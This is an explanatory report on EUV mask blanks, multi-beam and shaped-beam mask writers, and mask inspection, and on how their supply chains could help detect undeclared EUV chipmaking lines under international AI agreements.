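# EUV mask blanks, mask writers and mask inspection as evidence of undeclared EUV lithography

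## What does an EUV line need besides the scanner?

Chipmakers use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography to print the finest layers of an advanced chip. A machine called a scanner shines light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre) onto a mask, a plate that carries the pattern of one chip layer, and projects that pattern onto a silicon wafer. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells EUV scanners, so several proposals for international agreements on AI would have governments track these machines, and through them the factories that can make the best AI chips.

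An EUV scanner can't print anything without masks, which come from a small, separate industry with its own materials and machines. Whether getting masks would expose someone running a scanner in secret depends on what a mask requires, who sells those materials and machines, and how much of this the owner could do without.

### How a scanner prints a layer

The factory first coats the wafer with photoresist, a chemical that changes where light strikes it. The scanner exposes the resist with light that passes through the mask or reflects off it, a developer washes part of the resist away, and later steps etch or deposit material in the pattern that remains. The factory then coats the wafer again and prints the next layer. In *Photomask, Explained (2026)*, a guide for investors, Sean notes that the pattern on the mask is four times the size of the printed one, because the scanner's optics shrink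 it, and that one mask can print thousands of wafers.

A mask's pattern is permanent, and every layer of a chip has a different pattern, so in ordinary production each layer needs its own mask. According to the annual *Form 10-K* filing of Photronics, an American mask maker, customers normally buy masks in sets, with one mask per layer. Only some of the masks in an advanced set are EUV masks. The coarser layers are still printed using the older method, deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, which uses light with a wavelength of 193 or 248 nm.

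How fine a pattern a scanner can print follows from a formula called the Rayleigh criterion:

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ NA

The numerical aperture, NA, measures how much light the optics can collect, and k₁ is a factor that depends on the printing process. ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* gives an NA of 1.35 for its best DUV machines, which project light through a film of water, and 0.33 or 0.55 for its EUV machines. Dividing wavelength by NA gives about 143 nm for DUV and 41 nm or 25 nm for EUV. At the same k₁, an EUV scanner therefore prints features roughly three and a half to six times smaller than a DUV scanner does.

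Chipmakers can partly close that gap by exposing one layer several times with DUV light, using a different mask each time. Low, Turner and Dean (2026), in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, put the limit of this technique at the 7 nm node (a "node" is the industry's term for a generation of manufacturing process). So neither a 7 nm chip of unknown origin nor a large order of DUV masks is proof of an EUV scanner.

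### Why an EUV mask is a mirror

A DUV mask works like a photographic slide. Light passes through clear glass except where an opaque film, usually chrome, blocks it. EUV light cannot pass through such a mask, because almost everything absorbs it, including glass and, as the German laser maker TRUMPF points out, air. MKS's *Extreme UV Photolithography* says a transparent EUV mask could work in theory if its substrate were less than 100 nm thick, but a standard mask plate is about six millimetres thick.

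An EUV scanner directs its light with mirrors inside a vacuum chamber. Each mirror is a stack of very thin alternating layers, spaced so that their faint reflections add up. A mirror reflects at most about 70% of the light, so ten reflections in a row would leave less than 3%. The light is also hard to produce. According to ASML, its scanners make it by firing lasers at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second. The EUV mask is also a mirror, with a light-absorbing pattern on its surface.

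A DUV scanner sends light through its mask, so it cannot use an EUV mask, which reflects light. A mask shop (a plant that turns blank plates into finished masks) therefore cannot explain a stock of EUV plates by pointing to its DUV business. It could more plausibly claim that the plates are for research, since laboratories also use them, though in smaller numbers.

### One mask, from blank to scanner

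The mask begins as a blank, a very flat glass plate that already carries the mirror stack and an absorbing film. HOYA and AGC, both Japanese, are the main makers of EUV blanks.

At the mask shop, software converts the chip design into instructions for a mask writer, which uses electrons to draw the pattern in a layer of resist on the blank. A single beam takes too long to draw a dense pattern, and *Semiconductor Technology from A to Z* describes current writers as steering several hundred thousand beams in parallel. IMS Nanofabrication of Austria and NuFlare of Japan build these multi-beam writers. The shop then develops the resist and etches away the absorber this uncovers, leaving the mirror bare wherever the wafer should receive light. Applied Materials, an American toolmaker, sells etchers designed for EUV masks.

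The next step is inspection. Mask shops check each plate several times during production because a flaw can repeat on every chip the plate prints. Lasertec of Japan sells inspection tools that use 13.5 nm light, the same wavelength as the scanner. Older tools use DUV light.

EUV masks cost too much to throw away over one defect, so mask makers repair them by adding or removing material with a fine electron beam. Zeiss, the German firm that also supplies the optics in ASML's scanners, sells repair tools and an instrument called AIMS for checking the repairs. In *Experts at the Table*, a Semiconductor Engineering discussion among mask specialists, Thomas Scheruebl of Zeiss explained that AIMS lights the repaired spot with EUV under the same conditions as the scanner and records the image that would reach the wafer. The mask maker can then judge, without using the scanner, whether the defect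 would still print.

After cleaning, the mask may get a pellicle, a thin membrane stretched just above the pattern. Dust that lands on the membrane is out of focus and mostly does not print. Pellicles are routine for DUV masks but harder to use for EUV, because the light crosses the membrane on its way in and again on its way out, and nearly every material absorbs some of it. ASML developed an EUV pellicle, and Mitsui Chemicals of Japan makes it under licence.

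ASML made its pellicle removable because the membrane blocks the 193 nm light of older inspection tools, as Bryan Kasprowicz of Photronics explained in the same discussion. A factory with only those tools has to take the pellicle off, clean the mask, inspect it and put the pellicle back. A tool that works at 13.5 nm can inspect the mask through the pellicle. Some factories skip the pellicle and accept the extra risk from dust. Lasertec's *EUV mask-related inspection systems* shows equipment for wafer factories that use EUV masks both with and without pellicles.

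The finished mask travels in a double container. Toppan's *EUV Masks*, an older page from the mask maker now called Tekscend, describes how the outer pod stays at normal air pressure while the inner pod carries the mask into the scanner and goes down to vacuum. The mask then moves to the stage that holds it during exposure. Masks pick up contamination in use and go back for cleaning and inspection, so a working line needs cleaning and inspection equipment for as long as it runs.

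Most leading-edge chipmakers do all this in their own mask shops. Merchant firms such as Tekscend and Photronics sell masks to the rest. A merchant plant nearby does not guarantee a supply of EUV masks. Photronics runs two factories in China, but it does its research on chip masks, including EUV masks, mainly in Boise, Idaho.

### What a scanner registry would miss

The most direct way to monitor EUV lithography is to keep a list of the scanners. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, sketches a system in which states report to an international body the location, technical specifications and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip and of the machines that make them. For EUV scanners, this would amount to a registry. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that inspectors could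 also judge from a factory's EUV machines what it can make, and estimate from their number how much. *AI Chip Production Monitoring*, the commentary on one article of a draft treaty, calls for tighter rules for chipmaking equipment than for chips, because a chip is useful for a few years while a production line can turn out chips for many.

A list of ASML's EUV machines would be short, and ASML knows who bought each one. The company counts 314 systems in operation and 26 retired, according to an internal presentation obtained by Bloomberg and summarised in Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*. Each system weighs about 180 tonnes and travels on several aircraft.

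All of this depends on ASML being the only source of scanners. A scanner built by someone else has no bill of sale, delivery flight or serial number on record, and it enters the registry only if its owner reports it. Nuclear inspectors have had the same problem. Baker recounts that safeguards for non-nuclear-weapon states at first focused on facilities that governments had declared, and repeatedly failed to find undeclared ones.

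Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) judge in *How to Catch a GPU* that a secret factory could not produce frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex to build unnoticed, and they expect that to hold for some years. They also recommend tracking chipmaking equipment alongside chips as the requirements shrink. Baker's list of ways to find an undeclared factory includes monitoring what its suppliers sell. Mask blanks, mask writers and inspection tools are candidates for such monitoring.

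### Two kinds of hidden scanner

A *diverted scanner* is a machine that ASML built and sold lawfully, but that later moved to an undeclared site or stayed in use after its owner reported it as scrapped. Because it has a history, a registry with regular inspections has a fair chance of revealing that it is missing. Its owner can use standard-format masks. The most important fact about the owner is its location.

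A chipmaker in Taiwan, South Korea or the United States that hid one scanner while openly running others could keep buying from every supplier named above, and the hidden line's blanks would go unnoticed in a large legitimate order. An owner in China would find both harder. No ASML EUV machine has lawfully gone there, because the Dutch government blocked the first sale in 2019. *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, from the American think tank IAPS, describes the layers of restriction on other chipmaking tools. US rules cover particular items, buyers such as Huawei, and end uses including advanced AI chips. They can also apply to a Japanese toolmaker whose product relies on American technology, and Japan and the Netherlands have their own controls.

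ASML's engineers would also be unavailable. CNAS (2025), another American think tank, cites an expert who says ASML's tools need maintenance from the company about every six months. The report cites this in a discussion of immersion DUV machines, but an EUV scanner is unlikely to need less.

A *home-built scanner* comes from a national programme outside ASML's supply chain. China, which reportedly has a prototype, is the main practical case. Low and colleagues use the late 2030s as their baseline for Chinese EUV machines in large-scale commercial production. A secret government line could start earlier because it need not be commercial. ASML shipped its first EUV tools in 2006, thirteen years before chipmakers used its machines in volume, and a state that cared little about cost might accept a slow, unreliable scanner much earlier than a company would.

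On paper, the owner of a home-built scanner faces the same export controls as a Chinese owner of a diverted one. Both could still turn to domestic firms, stockpiles, older mask tools already in the country, and middlemen. IAPS reports that Huawei obtained older DUV scanners through networks of affiliated companies, and that American officials need the Chinese government's permission to inspect sites in China. Unlike the owner of a diverted scanner, a builder could also design the machine around whatever masks domestic industry can make. But a non-standard mask format would rule out ready-made foreign blanks, so the builder has a strong incentive to copy the standard one.

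### Five questions for each item

Whether a blank, a writer or an inspection tool would reveal a hidden line comes down to five questions.

1. **Is it necessary?** If a line can run without the item, even badly, then finding no purchases does not show that there is no line.
2. **Does it serve only EUV?** A tool that DUV mask shops also buy will set off false alarms.
3. **Do few firms supply it?** Two sellers can report their customers far more easily than fifty can.
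4. **How much of it does a line use?** A machine bought once leaves one record, possibly from years before any agreement. A consumable leaves a new record with each order.
5. **Can the owner make it at home?** If so, there may be no sale to observe at all.

ASML's scanner does well on the first three criteria because a line cannot run without it, it has no other use, and only one firm sells it. A line needs only a few scanners, but each is so large and well documented that the small number hardly matters. The registry would miss scanners that a country builds itself, so mask evidence would have to help detect those.

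A shipment of EUV pellicles to an undeclared site would be strong evidence of a scanner, because they have no use outside EUV. Few firms make them, and a busy line would wear them out and need more. But a line can run without pellicles, so an owner who wanted to avoid that evidence could leave the masks bare and lose some chips to dust.

The answers can also differ between the two kinds of owner, most of all on domestic production. Diverting an ASML scanner shows skill at smuggling or falsifying paperwork, but not at making mirrors. An owner who has built a scanner has already learned to coat mirrors for 13.5 nm light, and a mask blank is such a mirror.

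## What is an EUV mask blank, and who can make one?

A mask blank has to be far cleaner than a scanner's mirrors, so a company that can coat the mirrors can't necessarily make good blanks. The mask is in focus, so the scanner copies a speck on the blank onto the wafer at every exposure, whereas a speck on a projection mirror, which is out of focus, weakens the whole image very slightly. Researchers were forming images with such mirrors in the 1980s, according to *EUV mask technologies* (2024), a survey of the mask industry, but only two companies have managed to supply blanks for mass production.

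### From the glass up

A blank is a square plate, six inches (152 mm) on a side.

| Part, from the bottom up | Usual material | Rough thickness | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back coating | Chromium nitride | Tens of nm | Lets the scanner grip the mask with electric charge |
| Plate | Low-expansion glass | 6.35 mm | Keeps its shape as the mask warms |
| Mirror | 40 to 50 pairs of molybdenum and silicon layers | 280 to 350 nm | Reflects EUV light |
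| Cap | Ruthenium | A few nm | Protects the mirror during etching and repair |
| Absorber | Tantalum compound | 50 to 70 nm | Stops the light where the wafer should stay dark |

How much the glass expands matters because the mask absorbs light and warms up. Ordinary quartz glass expands by about half a millionth of its length per degree, so two points 100 mm apart would move 50 nm farther apart for each degree of warming. That is more than 12 nm on the wafer, about the width of a fine feature. The glass in an EUV blank expands at most a hundredth as much. A home-built scanner with a weak light source could probably use glass that expands more, because its mask would heat up less.

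A single boundary between the mirror's molybdenum and silicon layers reflects only about 0.15% of the light. Light that reflects from the second pair of layers travels farther than light that reflects from the first, by 2d cos θ, where d is the thickness of one pair and θ is the angle between the light and the perpendicular. The two waves reinforce each other when the extra distance equals one wavelength, λ. Physicists call this the Bragg condition:

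2d cos θ = λ

Light reaches an EUV mask at about 6° from the perpendicular, which gives a spacing of d = 13.5 ÷ (2 × 0.995), or about 6.8 nm. The wavelength is slightly longer inside the two materials, so the best spacing is about 6.9 or 7 nm. A typical pair of layers has 2.8 nm of molybdenum and 4.1 nm of silicon.

Forty pairs reflect roughly two-thirds of the light. Extra pairs add little, because hardly any light gets that deep. The spacing has to be very exact, because an error of 1% (0.07 nm, less than the width of an atom) shifts the wavelength the mirror reflects best by about 0.13 nm, away from the one the scanner's other mirrors reflect best.

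### Making a blank

Manufacture starts with polishing. After a general polish, the maker measures the plate's height across its surface, and a computer-controlled tool grinds down the high spots. A light final polish removes the damage from grinding, and cleaning removes the polishing grit.

Flatness matters more than it does for a DUV mask because EUV light arrives at an angle. If part of the mask sits too high, its image lands slightly to one side:

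sideways shift on the wafer = height error × tan 6° ÷ 4

A height error of 50 nm moves the image by 1.3 nm, which is a large shift when each layer of a chip has to line up with the one below. The back of the plate has to be just as flat, because the scanner pulls it against a flat holder and any unevenness bends the front. Hoya's plates averaged about 50 nm from highest to lowest point in 2012, and its best reached 30 nm. The industry's roadmap at the time set a target of 18 to 26 nm.

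The manufacturer then adds the mirror by ion-beam deposition. A beam of charged atoms knocks atoms off a block of molybdenum or silicon, and these settle on the glass. The machine alternates between the two blocks to lay down eighty or more layers. The manufacturer then bakes the stack to relieve stress and uses X-rays to check the spacing of the layers.

The maker then adds the cap, the absorber and the back coating by sputtering, a related process. Last, it spreads electron-sensitive resist over the plate and bakes it. The maker inspects the plate after polishing, after the mirror coating and after the final coating, because finding a defect early wastes less work.

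The deposition machine may be a bottleneck. Jinho Ahn, a professor at Hanyang University in Seoul, told the Korean trade publication TheElec that no company could make EUV blanks without ion-beam machines from Veeco, an American toolmaker, and that most Japanese blank makers used them. His claim is plausible for blanks that a chipmaker would buy, but less convincing for blanks in general. Laboratories also coat EUV mirrors by sputtering, so a state willing to accept more defects might not need Veeco's machines.

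Suppliers differ in how much they buy from others. AGC's product page *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography (EUV) Mask Blanks* describes AGC as the only supplier that does every step in-house, from making the glass to coating the resist. Hoya has used low-expansion glass from Corning, an American company.

### Why a one-nanometre bump matters

Some defects sit on top of the mirror or in its upper layers and block light. Others, called phase defects, start as a bump or pit on the glass. Each layer of the coating follows the shape beneath it, so the finished mirror has a bump or pit too. The bump or pit still reflects well, but the light coming off it is out of phase with the light around it.

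The size of the effect follows from the geometry. Light that reflects from the top of a bump of height h travels a distance h less on the way in and h less on the way out. One full wavelength corresponds to 360°, or 2π, of phase, so the shift is:

phase shift = 2π × 2h ÷ λ = 4πh ÷ λ

A bump 1 nm high shifts the phase of 13.5 nm light by 0.93 radians, or about 53°. At a height of 3.4 nm, the shift reaches 180°, and light from the bump cancels light from its surroundings. A 1 nm bump on the glass of a DUV mask would shift the phase of 193 nm light by only about 1°.

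The formula overstates the harm from very narrow bumps, because the scanner blurs a small spot together with the good mirror around it. In simulations for chips with lines 22 nm wide, a bump 60 nm across and 1.3 nm high, or only a few atoms, was enough to print.

A mask shop also cannot easily remove a phase defect, because the defect lies under about 280 nm of mirror and digging it out would destroy the layers above. So either the blank maker has to prevent the defect, or the mask shop has to shift the pattern to avoid it.

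### Defect counts, yields and moving the pattern

A defect count means little without the size of the smallest defect the inspection tool can detect. In 2009 Hoya's blanks had about 70 defects larger than 60 nm. Within about three years the company had cut this to single digits, with a best result of three. But a more sensitive tool, installed in late 2010, at first showed thousands of smaller defects, some of them false alarms. In early 2011 a blank had a few hundred defects larger than 25 nm, and one of the best blanks Hoya made over the next year or so had 20. The count rose steeply again when it included defects smaller than 25 nm.

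Hoya has since shown blanks with zero defects, according to *EUV mask technologies*. That is an achievement, but it doesn't show how many of the company's blanks reach that standard.

Blank makers don't disclose their yields, but a simple model shows how strongly yield depends on the number of defects a buyer will accept. Suppose a production line makes blanks with an average of ten printable defects each, scattered at random. The chance that a blank has no printable defects is e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000. If the buyer can work around as many as ten defects, 58% of the blanks are usable. Around 2012, blank engineers expected mask shops to cope with about ten phase defects per blank.

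Mask shops work around defects in a blank by moving the pattern. The blank comes with a map of its defects, measured from reference marks on the plate. Before the mask is written, software shifts the whole pattern slightly, and sometimes rotates it, until the defects fall where absorber will remain. The absorber keeps light from reaching the mirror there, so the defects don't print. If a defect still prints, the shop can sometimes trim the absorber next to it to make up for the lost light.

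How well this works depends on the layer. Suppose absorber covers 90% of a mask for contact holes, the small openings that connect one layer of a chip to another. A random position would hide all ten defects about 35% of the time. If absorber covers only half of the mask, as it might on a layer of dense lines, the chance falls to about one in a thousand. Software can test thousands of positions, but in a repeating pattern many are effectively the same. The real odds are worse because the defects have width and the map has some error.

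A mask shop with a stock of blanks can use the worst ones for the layers that tolerate defects best. The owner of a hidden line could do the same, and could also accept defects that a commercial chipmaker would not. If each exposure prints several small chips, a defect that prints ruins one of them each time. A large AI chip can fill the whole exposure area, so every copy would have the fault, although a design with spare processing units might still work with the damaged one switched off.

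Low-grade blanks are therefore useful to someone with a secret scanner. Blanks that fail a chipmaker's inspection, or that a supplier sells cheaply to test equipment, could still become working masks. A monitoring system that counted only sales of production-grade blanks would miss them.

### Who sells them

Hoya and AGC are the two mass producers of EUV mask blanks. Their market shares are less certain than market reports suggest, and sources disagree about which company is larger.

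According to Hoya's *Review of Operations* for fiscal 2025, the company has an "exceptionally high" share of the market for chip mask blanks and is the primary supplier for the most advanced EUV processes. An industry estimate puts Hoya's share of the EUV mask blank market at 70 to 75% and AGC's at 20 to 25%. Eastmoney's *空白掩膜版供需矛盾凸显* (2026), a Chinese news report, relayed this estimate from the Korean press.

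By contrast, the market-research report *Global EUV Mask Blanks Supply, Demand and Key Producers, 2026-2032* puts AGC first, with a share of more than 59%. This is hard to reconcile with Hoya's own account or with Eastmoney's report that Samsung now buys more than 90% of its EUV blanks from Hoya. QYResearch's figures also conflict with each other. One edition of its *EUV光罩基板的全球市場* puts the world market for EUV blanks in 2024 at $259 million, but in another QYResearch edition, sales in just three regions that year add up to about $592 million.

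The estimates agree that the two Japanese firms together have more than 90% of the market. For monitoring, that matters more than which one is ahead, because two companies could report nearly every commercial sale of a finished EUV blank. Blanks could also ship from outside Japan, since Hoya has a blank plant in Singapore.

Supply is also tight. Hoya (2024) told investors that it was struggling to keep up with demand and would add EUV production lines. It has since decided to build a second plant in Singapore for about 42 billion yen, but production there will not start until fiscal 2028. In November 2026, Eastmoney reported that Hoya couldn't fully meet Samsung's request for more blanks because other chipmakers also wanted more.

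A shortage makes it harder for an unknown buyer to get blanks without attracting attention. It would do less to expose a chipmaker that also runs declared scanners, because established customers often order more than they need when supplies are short.

### How long a new supplier takes

Hoya began its EUV project in 2000, made a prototype in 2006, opened a pilot line in 2012 and reached volume production in 2020. AGC began in 2003 and showed blanks that met the industry's requirements in 2017. These dates, from *EUV mask technologies*, cover all of development, not just the time a chipmaker took to approve the product. Development took longer than it had to because EUV scanners were years late, so neither firm had a large market to hurry for.

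The Korean company S&S Tech is a better test of how long a latecomer needs. It already made DUV blanks, had Samsung as a customer, and could see that EUV blanks would sell. According to its *Investors Relations* (2026), S&S Tech began its EUV work in 2017 and developed its first EUV blank in 2020. Its later targets slipped. Jang (2021), in *S&S Tech focusing on removing defects on EUV blank mask*, reported a plan for mass production in 2024. In July 2025, according to DIGITIMES Asia's *Samsung, S&S Tech advance EUV mask localization*, the company was aiming to pass Samsung's final quality certification in the second half of that year.

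That October the company finished a dedicated EUV centre. Asia Business Daily's *S&S Tech Completes "Yongin EUV-dedicated Center"* put the cost at about 100 billion won, or roughly $70 million. In January 2026 Tsai and Kuo's *Samsung will adopt South Korea-made mask blanks to EUV process* reported that the blanks were in final evaluation and could be adopted from the second quarter. By April Samsung was trying Korean-made blanks on its 4 nm line, according to DIGITIMES Asia's *Samsung tests domestic EUV masks to cut Japan reliance at 4nm*.

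They were still in final evaluation in November, so this last stage alone has taken at least ten months, and the whole effort has gone nine years without approval. Eastmoney reported that the coating's main properties were good enough but that particles remained a problem. This fits the physics, because keeping the plate clean takes years and is harder than getting the layers right.

Approval isn't permanent either. Samsung used to buy about a fifth of its EUV blanks from AGC but cut back after quality problems and a change in specifications.

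These long delays are weak evidence of how long a state would need to make blanks for its own use. Samsung can reject S&S Tech's blanks because it can buy better ones from Hoya. A government with no other supplier might have started using similar blanks years earlier and accepted the lost chips. S&S Tech had developed a blank within about three years of starting, and it still has only 335 employees.

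### What else a blank could be for

A finished EUV blank has almost no use outside EUV lithography. It is the same size as a DUV blank, so an inspector couldn't identify it from the shape of the plate or its box, but could do so by measuring the mirror with X-rays. A mirror whose layers repeat about every 6.9 nm was designed to reflect 13.5 nm light arriving almost straight on. Telescopes and physics laboratories also use molybdenum-silicon mirrors, but not usually on flat six-inch plates with an absorber on top.

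A future format, the 12-inch mask, would be even easier to recognise. ASML (2026) said in a September press release that Samsung had joined an industry effort to develop these masks for scanners with an NA of 0.55.

Hoya's DUV blanks are also selling well, partly because of demand from China and partly because chips with EUV layers still need DUV masks for their other layers. A rise in a country's total purchases of mask blanks is therefore weak evidence of EUV lithography, so sales records need to list EUV and DUV blanks separately.

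Not every EUV blank becomes a mask for making chips. Other buyers and uses include:

- Mask makers developing a process before they have orders for it. Dai Nippon Printing, a Japanese firm that sells masks to chipmakers, has developed one for 3 nm EUV masks.
- Companies that build mask writers, etchers, inspection tools and repair tools, and need plates to test them on. Some of these plates have bumps of known size, put there on purpose to find out what an inspection tool can see.
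- Resist makers, who try new materials on real blanks because the layers underneath affect the result.
- ASML and its customers, for test masks that check how a scanner is performing.
- Research institutes such as imec in Belgium, and universities with small EUV exposure tools.

It is unclear how many blanks these buyers use. *Global EUV Mask Blanks Supply, Demand and Key Producers, 2026-2032* assigns about 90% of the market to "semiconductor" use, but it lists "integrated circuit" as a separate category, so we can't assume the other 10% is research. Hoya and AGC know most of these buyers well, and several buyers can show visitors the tool or experiment the blanks are for. A new laboratory would still be a reasonable cover story for a small order.

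Someone who makes their own mask blanks leaves much less specific evidence of EUV. They buy low-expansion glass, which is also used in telescope mirrors; molybdenum and silicon, which have many uses; and ion-beam machines, which also coat hard disk parts. Buying any one of these would not point to EUV without other evidence.

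## Does an EUV mask need a multi-beam writer?

Mask shops normally use a multi-beam writer to draw the pattern on an EUV blank, but they can also use an older machine, the variable-shaped-beam writer. The older machine is slower and, with the resists that suit it, less accurate. A secret government line could tolerate those drawbacks more easily than a company that sells chips.

### Two ways to draw with electrons

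The two machines divide up the pattern differently.

A variable-shaped-beam writer passes a single beam through two openings. The machine trims the beam to a small rectangle or triangle by shifting where it lands on the second opening. It exposes that shape in the resist (a "shot"), steers the beam to the next position, waits for the electronics to settle and fires again. The write time therefore grows with the number of shots. A curve takes many more shots than a plain rectangle because the machine has to approximate it with a staircase of tiny rectangles.

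A multi-beam writer spreads its electrons over a plate with a grid of holes. In the MBM-1000, NuFlare's first model, the grid is 512 by 512, which makes 262,144 beams. Each beam passes between two electrodes on a chip, which can push it into a metal stop so that it never reaches the mask. Lenses shrink the whole grid by a factor of 200, and the mask moves underneath it. Each beam exposes a spot 10 nm wide, and the machine can set each spot's exposure to any of about a thousand levels (Matsumoto, Inoue and colleagues, 2016, *Multi-Beam Mask Writer MBM-1000 and its Application Field*). To place an edge partway across a spot, it gives that spot part of the full dose. The grid sweeps the whole pattern area whatever the design, so a complicated mask takes no longer to write than a simple one.

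### How long one mask takes

The time on a multi-beam writer depends mainly on how much charge the resist needs:

charge = dose × written area

write time = charge ÷ total beam current

Suppose the resist needs a dose of 100 microcoulombs (µC) per square centimetre, and the pattern covers 100 by 130 mm, which is nearly the largest area a scanner can print from a standard mask. That area is 130 square centimetres, so the total charge is 13,000 µC. Matsumoto, Yamashita and colleagues give the MBM-1000's total current as 500 nanoamps, or 0.5 µC per second, in *Multi-beam mask writer MBM-1000 for advanced mask making*. At that current, writing the mask takes 26,000 seconds, or 7.2 hours. The calculation uses the whole area because the grid of beams also has to pass over the parts that stay unexposed, with its beams switched off.

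For the older writer, the sum is:

write time = number of shots × (exposure per shot + settling time)

The exposure time per shot is the dose divided by the current density. NuFlare's EBM-9500, a variable-shaped-beam writer designed for the 7 nm node, delivers 1,200 amps per square centimetre, so each exposure takes 83 nanoseconds. The calculation assumes a settling time of 50 nanoseconds and one pass over the mask.

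| Shots on the mask | EBM-9500 (one shaped beam) | MBM-1000 (multi-beam) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 3.7 hours | 7.2 hours |
| 300 billion | 11 hours | 7.2 hours |
| 700 billion | 26 hours | 7.2 hours |

The last row is the most relevant to advanced chips. *EUV Mask technology* (Suzuki, 2021), a presentation from Dai Nippon Printing (DNP), puts high-end masks at more than 700 billion shots. The write time would be 20 hours with an assumed settling time of 20 nanoseconds, and 36 hours with 100 nanoseconds. A second pass over the mask would also add time, because the beam would have to settle twice as many times.

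The older machine has a maximum current of 700 nanoamps, more than the MBM-1000's, but only about 19 nanoamps get through when it trims the beam to a 40 nm square. The MBM-1000 still delivers 250 nanoamps with half its beams switched off.

On these assumptions, the two machines take equally long at about 195 billion shots. In 2016 Matsumoto and colleagues estimated that the multi-beam tool would be faster above 200 billion shots per pass, for doses over 75 µC per square centimetre. NuFlare raised the crossover to about 300 billion in 2017, and *Multi-beam mask writer MBM-1000*, a paper based on tests of an upgraded machine, puts it at 500 billion per pass. For simple masks, the older writer therefore compared better with the new one than NuFlare first expected.

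Actual multi-beam write times are longer than the calculated 7.2 hours. Suzuki reports about 12 hours per plate at DNP, and Samsung's EUV masks took 14 to 18 hours in 2023. The simple formula leaves out the extra dose that isolated shapes need and the time the stage takes to reverse at the end of each strip.

It also leaves out the time needed to deliver the pattern data. The pattern in this example has 130 trillion spots. At 10 bits per spot, the MBM-1000 would need 1.2 hours to deliver the data once at its planned rate of 300 gigabits per second, and writers go over a mask several times to average out errors. With a fast resist, which needs little charge, data delivery limits the writing speed. NuFlare's later machines have more current, so data delivery limits them at higher doses too. According to *Multi-beam mask writer MBM-2000PLUS* (2022), that model's write time stays the same for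 any dose up to 170 µC per square centimetre.

### Who sells multi-beam writers, and who has them

IMS and NuFlare have each released several generations of multi-beam mask writers. IMS's current machines cover nodes from 32 nm to 2 nm, according to Tekscend Photomask (2024). Yasuda (2024) writes in *Recent advancement and future plans on electron multi-beam mask writers* that NuFlare's MBM-3000 has twice as many beams as the model before it. NuFlare's newest machine, the MBM-4000, won a Japanese industry award in June 2026, according to PR Times' *Received Excellence Award at 'Semiconductor of the Year 2026'* (2026).

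| Maker | Model | Introduced | Beams | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMS | MBMW-101 | 2016 | 262,144 | 7 nm node |
| IMS | MBMW-201 | 2019 | About 262,000 | 5 and 3 nm |
| IMS | MBMW-100 Flex | 2023 | About 262,000 | Older nodes |
| IMS | MBMW-301 | 2023 | About 590,000 | 2 nm |
| NuFlare | MBM-1000 | 2017 | 262,144 | 5 nm |
| NuFlare | MBM-2000 | 2021 | About 250,000 | 3 nm |
| NuFlare | MBM-3000 | 2023 | About 500,000 | Beyond 3 nm |
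| NuFlare | MBM-4000 | By 2026 | – | 1.4 nm class |

There are few multi-beam writers. IMS had 50 in the field in June 2023 (Peters and Stolberg, *Multi-Beam Writers Are Driving EUV Mask Development*). That is about seven a year since the first model went on sale. A comparable figure for NuFlare is harder to find. *Electron Multibeam Mask Writing for Leading-Edge Chip Manufacturing* (Trojer, Löschner and Platzgummer, 2026) names Intel, Micron, Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC as manufacturers that depend on such fast mask writing. DNP and Tekscend also have IMS machines.

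Intel controls IMS. It acquired IMS in 2015 and in 2023 agreed to sell about 20% to the investment firm Bain Capital and about 10% to TSMC (CRN, *Intel Sells 10 Percent Stake In Advanced Chip Tool Business To TSMC*). Both deals valued IMS at about $4.3 billion. *Intel expands production of photomasks in California* (Shilov, 2026) still described IMS as an Intel subsidiary in July 2026. NuFlare belongs to the Toshiba group. A tender offer for NuFlare's shares opened in November 2019 (Toshiba Electronic Devices & Storage, *Notice Regarding Results of Tender Offer for Shares of NUFLARE TECHNOLOGY, INC*, 2020).

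A list of multi-beam writers would need reports from only two suppliers. But one of them, IMS, is partly owned by Intel and TSMC, which run EUV scanners themselves. A rule requiring IMS to report its customers would therefore have it reporting on its owners and their competitors. Intel runs IMS as a standalone business, which helps, but a treaty body would probably want to check the list against other evidence.

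### How mask shops managed before

For ten years after ASML's first EUV tools, IMS had no production multi-beam writer to sell, and almost all the masks chipmakers used to develop EUV lithography came from single-beam writers. A single-beam writer can therefore make an EUV mask that prints, but it is harder to determine whether it can make one good enough for a useful chip.

It is unclear which machines wrote the first EUV masks for volume production around 2019. Multi-beam writers had been on sale for three years by then. IMS had aimed its first model at the 7 nm node, and DNP was using a multi-beam writer in production in 2018. Some mask makers may have used both multi-beam writers and the older kind, since the older kind was good enough for simpler layers.

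People in the industry disagreed about whether EUV masks needed a multi-beam writer. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Next-Gen Mask Writer Race Begins*, from 2017, Jeff Farnsworth of Intel's mask shop said the older writer "can do it" for EUV masks but takes a long time. Tom Faure of the chipmaker GlobalFoundries called multi-beam writers a benefit at 7 nm but not an absolute necessity, and expected to need them at 5 nm. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Inside Photomask Writing*, Hirokazu Yamada of NuFlare also expected that they would generally be needed at 5 nm.

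Elmar Platzgummer, the chief executive of IMS, disagreed. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Multi-Beam Mask Writing Finally Comes Of Age*, he said multi-beam writing was a must as soon as EUV went into production. Silicon Semiconductor's *eBeam Initiative*, an article about an industry group that promotes electron-beam tools, goes further, describing the older writers as unable to meet EUV's resolution requirements.

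Farnsworth's view deserves the most weight because it went against Intel's commercial interest. Intel already owned IMS, so it stood to gain from a claim that EUV masks needed IMS's multi-beam writer. Platzgummer was selling the machine, and he was talking about production that had to be profitable.

Feature sizes also indicate that 7 nm masks were comfortably within reach of the older single-beam technology, while the finest shapes on 5 nm masks were close to its limit. A chip's main features are four times larger on the mask, and an older writer can draw those. The smallest shapes on a mask are assist features, thin bars that don't print themselves but help nearby features print sharply. GlobalFoundries expected EUV masks to need none at 7 nm, where the smallest feature on the mask would be about 40 nm. At 5 nm it expected assist features and a minimum of 24 nm. In a test by Matsumoto and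 colleagues, their multi-beam prototype wrote 20 nm lines, but the EBM-9000, an older single-beam model, failed to.

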